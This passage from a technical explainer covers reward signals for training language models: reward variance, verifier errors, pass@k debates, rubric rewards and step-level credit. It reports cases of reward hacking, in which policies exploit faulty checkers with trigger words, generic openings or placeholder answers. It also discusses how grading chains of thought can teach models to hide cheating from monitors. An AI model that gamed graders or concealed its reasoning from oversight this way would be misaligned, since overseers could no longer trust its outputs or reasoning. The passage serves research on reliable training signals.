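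A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. The policy improves arbitrarily slowly with the first, which ranks every pair of responses correctly. It improves quickly with the second, which ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above all others. This proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, and both theorems assume exact gradients. The second theorem is about the time to reach a fixed improvement, so it doesn't imply that the inaccurate reward model produces a better final policy.

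To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment as the measure of a response's true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the mix of training pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a version of ArmoRM's reward that kept the ranking but moved the scores closer together. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Every run used RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, and made six passes through the prompts.

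| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the policy only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

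The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

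The negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule. It comes from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, and they say the relationship varies with the choice of reward models. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

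In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found the same trends when they multiplied all the scores by a constant to increase their variance. They explain that when the variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise as well. More rollouts per prompt might help. *MMR1* (2025) proves that under REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance.

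Because reward variance depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for every policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true quality.

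Other experiments suggest that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the training prompts was a much better predictor of which reward model would train the best policy than accuracy on the newer RewardBench2. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. The largest reward model gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. A higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily mean a better ArenaHard result.

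How good a reward model is also depends on how a developer uses it. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Only the ranking of the responses matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. The squeezed reward that worked poorly for training would therefore be ideal for best-of-N sampling.

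### Training on ranks alone

Pairwise comparisons show which response is better, but a policy-gradient update also depends on how much better it is. The Bradley-Terry model estimates this difference, but the estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that reward models rank responses well but measure the differences in quality between them poorly. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, therefore uses only the ranking.

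GOPO modifies GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes a response's advantage as its distance from the group's mean reward, in standard deviations. GOPO uses the response's rank instead. The best of $G$ responses gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced in between:

$$A_i = 2-\frac{4\,(\mathrm{rank}_i-1)}{G-1}$$

Suppose four responses score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. GRPO's advantages are about +0.61, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73, so the update mostly makes the last response less likely. GOPO's are +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, so the third response also becomes less likely, although its score is only 0.02 below the best. This is useful if the reward model's small score differences are reliable, but it amplifies noise if they aren't.

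Choi and colleagues compared GOPO and GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on summarizing Reddit posts, open-ended chat and following instructions, with eight responses per prompt. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. GPT-5 then judged pairs of responses from the two methods at the same point in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it preferred GOPO's response 52% to 61% of the time on summarization and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the checkpoint and sampling settings. GOPO also scored higher on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions.

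Despite the win rates, ranks may not explain all of GOPO's gain in speed, because its advantages are also larger than GRPO's. With eight responses per prompt, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so GOPO's advantages are about 31% larger overall. Choi and colleagues derive this difference and connect it with GOPO's faster drift from the reference model. Larger advantages also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the speed-up comes from their size alone. The GPT-5 comparisons and IFEval are better evidence of quality than the validation reward, which comes from the same reward model used in training. When GOPO had matched GRPO's best validation reward, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's responses to those of the fully trained GRPO model only 50% to 53% of the time.

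## Automatically checked correctness as a reward signal

For some tasks, a program can check the answers, so developers don't need to collect annotators' preferences or train a reward model on them. The program returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Unlike a reward model's score, a reward of 1 means the same thing on every prompt. But a single 0 or 1 carries very little information about a response, and the program can return the wrong value.

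### How the checks work

For a mathematics problem, the developer needs a reference answer and usually prompts the model to mark its final answer, for example by putting it in a box. The verifier finds the marked answer, standardizes its spacing and formatting, and checks whether it equals the reference. It may compare the two as strings, allow a small numerical tolerance, or use computer algebra.

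Testing equality is harder when the answer is a formula. Aggarwal and colleagues found that math-verify, a widely used checking library, failed to match $-4ni$ with $-4in$ because the symbol order and the typesetting of $i$ differed. Developers can instead show a language model the problem, the reference answer and the new answer, and ask whether the two answers match. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on 168 answer pairs for which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 gave different verdicts, and human annotators agreed with o3 on 94% of them. Even the verdicts of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched the annotators' on 92%.

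For code, the verifier runs the program on unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and returns 1 if the program passes them all. Rewarding a program for passing only some of the tests is a form of partial credit. For proofs, the model writes in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The developer has to supply a formal statement of the theorem but not a reference proof.

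In each case the reward depends only on whether the response passes the check. Suppose a response to the multiplication problem reads "17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, so the product is 408." Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the response receives a reward of 1 and the update reinforces the two false products along with the answer. Similarly, the reward for code that passes doesn't depend on its readability, and the reward for a valid proof doesn't depend on its length.

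### Which prompts give a signal

Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate on a prompt. The average reward is $p$, and because a 0/1 reward equals its own square, the reward variance is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

The same factor appears in the update. With $p$ as the baseline, a correct response has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one has an advantage of $-p$. Let $\bar s_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ be the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over correct and wrong responses. Weighting each kind of response by how often it occurs gives

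$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]\;\propto\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

The expected update points from wrong responses towards correct ones, and its size scales with the reward variance. With a learned reward model, the developer can change the variance by changing the model. With a correct verifier, the reward depends only on whether the response is correct, so the developer has to choose prompts of suitable difficulty instead.

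Sampling makes hard prompts even less useful. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of $p$, the probability of drawing both a success and a failure is $1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$, which is almost 100% when $p$ is 50%, 81% when $p$ is 10%, and 15% when $p$ is 1%. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 98% of the batches contain only failures and are wasted.

### Many policies are optimal

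Without a KL penalty, a 0/1 reward leaves all policies that are always correct tied for the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out which of them the penalty selects. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the wrong responses lose their probability and the correct ones keep their proportions, so $\pi^*$ approaches

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/p_{\mathrm{ref}} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

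where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman calls this the *filtered model*. A developer could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones. Of all the policies that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, $-\ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

When $\beta$ is above zero, the optimal policy has a pass rate of

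$$\mu=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}+p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

To aim for a 90% pass rate, a developer needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target pass rate $\mu$ and calculating $\beta$ from it. But a run normally uses one $\beta$ for all its prompts, and the reference model's pass rate varies between them, so the target $\mu$ also differs from prompt to prompt.

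The filtered model is always correct and as varied as the reference model allows, but a network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the starting model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy's third token depends only on its second, so the policy can't represent the filtered model. It put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at $\beta=0.2$, and 97% on 000 alone at $\beta=0.1$. The filtered model would give almost half its probability to the six correct sequences whose tokens aren't all the same.

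Part of this loss was unavoidable, because a policy that ignores the first token when it chooses the last can produce at most three different sequences if it is always correct. But the policy's structure did not require the further collapse from three sequences to one. Collapse at small $\beta$ also occurred when Dymetman made the policy flexible enough to represent the filtered model exactly, so how training proceeds also matters.

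One alternative is to train the policy to imitate the reference model's correct responses, which targets the filtered model directly. In the toy example, the best policy by this measure stayed much more varied, but it was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the starting model. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction about language models, not a theorem. The experiment shows a conflict between accuracy and variety in one very restricted policy, and the conflict may be much milder in a large network.

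### Where verifiers make mistakes

This section has so far assumed that the verifier is always right. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) bring together 58 studies of what happens when the verifier is wrong. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects.

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one comparison on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings that developers rarely report. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms.

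Unit tests tend to produce false positives, because a wrong program passes if no test covers its mistake. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Tests can also reject correct programs. In one audit, 61.9% of tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference repair. With proofs, the main risk is in translating the problem into formal language. The Lean kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the problem its author intended.

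Language models used as verifiers usually accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some language models even accept a response consisting of a single colon.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

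Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate, and suppose that errors strike at random among wrong responses and among correct ones. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier, is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

The baseline removes what the two averages share, so the expected update is $J$ times the update from a perfect verifier. Optimizers that also rescale their advantages add a further factor. On the MATH-500 figures, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, training improves the policy, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At $J=0$, the reward carries no information about correctness. When $J$ is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and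 training makes the policy worse.

Experiments broadly support this. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, which corresponds to $J=0.2$, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. With correct verdicts it reached 75.9%. With 50% reversed, where $J=0$, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where $J=0.4$, so the formula doesn't fully account for how much noise a given model can tolerate.

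Random errors can also lower the final accuracy, and with a KL penalty they always do. The average reward is $\rho^+ + J$ for a correct response and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one, so the optimal policy is the same as with a perfect verifier and a penalty strength of $\beta/J$. A verifier with $J=0.5$ therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and longer training doesn't undo that.

Many verifier errors are systematic. A checker may reject every fraction, or a judge may approve every response that opens with a certain phrase. Training can make responses that benefit from a systematic error more common, which it can't do with random errors. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks with a deliberately broken checker. When the checker accepted any response containing the trigger word "python", almost all the policy's answers ended up wrong. A false positive triggered by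 the opening "Certainly" did less damage. A trigger that worked only half the time did none, because it gave the policy too little extra reward. The damage followed the product of how often the starting policy produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

The results below come from Gupta and Joshi's synthesis. The experiments used different tasks and models, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

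| Verifier error | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Correct answers rejected by ordinary rules | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Random errors in unit tests, $J=0.3$, mostly false negatives | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Random errors in unit tests, $J=0.3$, mostly false positives | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| False positive for the opening "Certainly" | 85.6% | 64.3% |
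| False positive for "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. A false positive that the policy can trigger may start out rare and end up in nearly every response. When Zhao and colleagues trained against a language-model judge that tended to accept generic openings as correct, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Policies also learn to avoid systematic false negatives, and the resulting behavior can be harmless or odd. One policy answered in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

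This conclusion comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards are random. Studies also tend to measure a verifier's error rates on a fixed set of responses before training. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a verifier that had no reference answer caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

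### Better verifiers

Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers, so a developer can limit a second check to the answers the rules reject. TinyV, which sends those answers to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% slower. Replacing the rules altogether sometimes achieves less. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, which classifies answers far more accurately than math-verify, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

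Larger gains are possible when answers are hard to check. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on two datasets and changed only the verifier. DeepScaleR contains competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The Principia Collection contains graduate-level problems whose answers are objects such as matrices, sets and equations. The scores are averages over several benchmarks. The model averaged 13.3 on them before GRPO training.

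| Verifier used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (1.5-billion-parameter model) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large general model) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made a large difference for complex answers but little for numerical ones. With general-verifier, the policy performed worse after training than before, even though this verifier had agreed with human annotators on 83% of the 168 disputed pairs. Math-verify agreed with them on only 6%, but this figure makes it look worse than it is because the set contained only pairs on which math-verify disagreed with o3.

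Aggarwal and colleagues take the result as evidence that a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. That is hard to reconcile with the runs that were not ruined by reversing 40% of verdicts. More likely, general-verifier had false positives that the policy learned to trigger, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. GPT-OSS-120B may also have had an advantage because it generated the reference answers for the Principia Collection.

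### Accepted errors that spread during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how false positives grow. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and they follow the exact gradient instead of a sampled estimate. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error. The acceptance rate is $p=p_G+p_H$, and $q=p_H/p$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Training raises $p$, but the reward doesn't depend on how $p$ divides into its two parts. With $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the average gradients of the log-probability over correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, they derive

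$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big]$$

Accepted errors become more likely relative to correct responses whenever the bracket is positive. Its second term is never negative and increases with $q$, because more of the reward goes to accepted errors when there are more of them. The first term can have either sign, and is positive if the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses.

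In three runs of a small simulated problem, the reward rose steadily, but the change in correctness depended on the initial share of errors among accepted responses. Correctness improved throughout when that share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

Monitoring the same data more carefully doesn't help. The training record consists of prompts, responses, verdicts and quantities computed from them, so it looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using this record alone can be guaranteed to detect accepted errors, or to reduce them without also reducing correct responses. The proof allows for any pattern of correctness consistent with the verdicts. Someone who reads a response and notices that the arithmetic is wrong is adding knowledge that the verifier didn't supply.

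The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted responses for true correctness, then use the results to find a change to the weights that makes the known errors less likely. The method removes the part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Acceptance therefore keeps growing at the same rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

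They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B by having the model replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to produce a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% responses that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct responses was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

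This run shows how misleading $J$ can be when errors are systematic. At the start, the verifier accepted roughly 43% of wrong responses and rejected no correct ones, so $J$ was about 0.57. Random errors at that rate would only have slowed learning. The 2.2% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary training, because Moya and colleagues planted the shortcut in every prompt, taught the model to use it, and used audits that were never wrong.

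### New abilities or likelier solutions

It is unclear how much a model can learn from a correctness reward, even with a perfect verifier. The update only reinforces responses that the policy already samples, so training might just make existing solutions more likely. Researchers test this by comparing models on *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem with pass rate $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$.

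An invented example with two problems shows how the ranking of two models can depend on $k$.

| Model | Pass rate, problem A | Pass rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training more than doubles the chance of success on a single attempt. But the trained model never solves problem B, which the original model almost always solves within 64 attempts.

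Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models trained on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Six optimizers gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

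The main objection is that a model can succeed through lucky guesses when $k$ is large. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniform random guessing would hit the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. They examined 25 elementary problems from GSM8K that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they found one for 5 of 6 problems. Guessing also can't explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test.

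In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each response several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

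The gap was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The AIME result also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but the judge is itself a reasoning model and might be more lenient towards a trained model's tidy reasoning than towards a base model's untidy but valid work.

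They also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $a$, and flawed reasoning does so with probability $b$. If a share $c$ of the rollouts reason correctly and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's expected advantages in a large group are

$$\frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{for correct reasoning},\qquad \frac{-c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{for flawed reasoning}$$

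So valid reasoning becomes more likely on average as long as $a>b$. If the aim is valid reasoning, this is the verifier-error formula again, with lucky answers as false positives and $a-b$ as $J$. The theorem has the same weakness as the analysis of random errors, because a particular flawed method that usually gets the right answer can still become more common, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't show whether training produces solutions that the base model lacks, since it would hold even if training only made the model's existing valid reasoning more likely.

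After 180 steps of their own training run, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still came from flawed reasoning. Once every answer to a question is correct, the reward variance is zero, and that question no longer pushes the policy towards better reasoning.

Other results conflict with Yue and colleagues more directly. Wen and colleagues cite the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, who reported higher pass@k up to $k=1{,}024$ and a lasting advantage on recent coding problems, where guessing is implausible. They also cite ProRL, which trained for longer and found new reasoning patterns along with a loss in pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) argued the opposite of Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, which controls the order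 in which the model trains on problems. A curriculum could plausibly help because a problem with a pass rate of one in a million gives almost no signal, but practice on related easier problems may raise its pass rate until the policy starts to sample solutions.

That possibility also blurs the distinction between new and existing abilities. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any solution, as Yue and colleagues point out. A solution that takes a million attempts to find is useless to someone who can make only a hundred, so training that makes it common has in practice added an ability. This objection does not undermine the finding that training reduced coverage. On many benchmarks, the trained models failed on problems that their starting models could solve within a few hundred attempts, as expected if training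 concentrates probability on a few of the correct responses and neglects the harder problems.

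## Model judges, rubrics and partial credit

Many responses that developers want to improve have no reference answer for a program to match, and comparisons from qualified annotators are expensive. In these cases, developers use checklists, language model judges, partial credit, and sums of several scores. These signals differ in who or what judges the response, the standard applied, and the scale used.

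| Signal | Judge | Standard | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | annotators | their own taste and the labelling instructions | better or worse |
| Correctness reward | program | reference answer, tests or proof rules | 0 or 1 |
| AI preferences | language model | general written principles | better or worse |
| Rubric reward | language model | checklist for this prompt | usually 0 to 1 |
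| Step-level reward | person, model or sampled completions | quality of each step | one score per step |
| Share of tests passed | program | tests | 0 to 1 |
| Weighted sum | any mixture | several | one number |

The names RLHF and RLVR fit only the top two rows comfortably.

### Preferences from a language model

In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced human preference labels on harmlessness with labels from a language model. The researchers wrote a short list of principles. For each pair of responses, they drew one principle at random and asked the model which response satisfied it better. They kept the model's probabilities for the two options, so a label could be 80–20 instead of a single choice. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and to human labels on helpfulness, and trained the policy against it as in ordinary RLHF.

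A model replaces the human judge and applies a written set of principles, while the scale and the optimizer can stay the same as with human feedback. Anyone can read the principles, but how the model interprets them is harder to inspect.

A judge can also supply rewards directly, without a separate reward model. In RLLM, a language model compares several responses, and its judgments serve as the rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues first train this judge by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A judge trained on the policy's own responses worked better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that they prompted without further training.

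### A checklist for each prompt

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give every prompt its own list of criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and a language model decides whether the response meets it ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

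A rubric reward whose only criterion is "matches the reference answer" is the correctness reward. In a variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven items. Two are essential (weight 1.0): applying the formula and recommending about 150. Three are important (0.7), one is optional (0.3), and one covers a pitfall to avoid (0.9), so the weights add up to 5.3.

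Labeling a criterion "essential" gives it more weight, but other criteria can together outweigh it. If a response carefully works out the 780 and recommends giving all of it, a lenient judge could still pass it on the formula, the calculation steps, the patient's data and the optional remark, for a reward of 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. A response that says only "about 150 over four hours" meets the dosing criterion and perhaps avoids the pitfall, for a reward of at most 1.9/5.3, or 0.36.

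Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria from physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 of the conversations and held out 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini rated 16 rollouts per prompt on a scale of 1 to 10. The five runs below differ only in the standard used for rating.

| What the judge received besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
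|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first run and the best one, and turning it into a rubric adds the other 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric run significantly surpasses the run with reference answers, but the difference of 0.3 points is too small to be strong evidence of an improvement.

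HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on them. In the main comparison, the same model supplied the rewards and graded the final test. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because it is a multiple-choice science test. Training on rubrics gave up to 7% higher accuracy on it, in relative terms, than training on plain ratings.

Importance labels did not raise the score. Rubrics without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full version and 34.9% for essential criteria alone. The single overall rating also beat the weighted sum, perhaps because a judge that sees the whole rubric can penalize a dangerous dose more heavily than the formula allows. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic criteria.

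Training can combine rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a training run that used correctness rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either signal alone.

### What the grader is shown

The HealthBench runs show that the same judge can produce a different reward signal when given different information, but more information isn't always better. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. The judge saw a research question and the abstract of a real paper that addressed it, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposed idea matched the abstract.

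The policy learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared it with the abstract and rewarded the match. It could make this error because it had been given the abstract.

Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two analysts that debate the match and an evaluator that makes the final decision. On 177 expert-labelled examples, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% to 100%. They had tested each revision of the judge on the same examples, so the share would probably be lower on new responses. This measure also doesn't count good ideas that the judge rejected.

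Developers of reasoning models must decide whether the grader sees the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought. The aim is to stop models from learning to evade monitoring of their reasoning. If a grader penalizes a chain of thought that mentions cheating, the policy can raise its reward either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

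Training still affects the chain of thought when it is hidden from the grader. The advantage applies to the reasoning tokens too, so reasoning that tends to precede high-scoring answers becomes more likely. But two rollouts with identical answers receive the same reward, even if their reasoning differs.

The grader's inputs are easy to get wrong, and a description of the intended reward won't reveal such errors. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. A second Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against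 the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, covers a similar error at Anthropic, which reported exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A step-level reward gives each part of a response its own score. People can mark the steps, or a model trained on their marks can do it. Developers can also stop a response after each step, sample many completions from that point, and count how many reach the right answer. Let $V_t$ be the probability of eventually reaching the right answer after step $t$. The credit for the step is then

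$$a_t=V_t-V_{t-1}$$

Suppose the policy starts with a 50% chance of solving 17 × 24. In the polished wrong answer, the chance rises to 80% after "17 × 20 is 340", falls to 5% after "17 × 4 is 58", and reaches zero after the final "398". Each step's credit is the change in this chance: +0.30, −0.75 and −0.05. The credits add up to −0.50, the advantage that the correctness reward gives the whole response. Splitting the advantage this way makes the correct step more likely and puts most of the penalty on the error.

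Partial credit works less well if the developer gives a point for every valid step. "17 × 20 = 340" earns one point, while "17 × 10 = 170, and 170 + 170 = 340" earns two. Without a limit on the total points, the policy can raise its reward by splitting its work into smaller steps.

Credits from sampled completions avoid this, but they measure whether a step helps reach the right answer, not whether it is valid. In the response whose two wrong products, 350 and 58, add up to the correct 408, the second error earns positive credit because it raises the chance of reaching that answer. A judge that reads the steps could catch both errors, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematics for this reason. However, using such a judge on steps in the chain of thought conflicts with OpenAI's guideline. Sampling completions requires checking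 only the final answers. It requires extra computation, but step labels from people are expensive to collect.

### Adding several scores together

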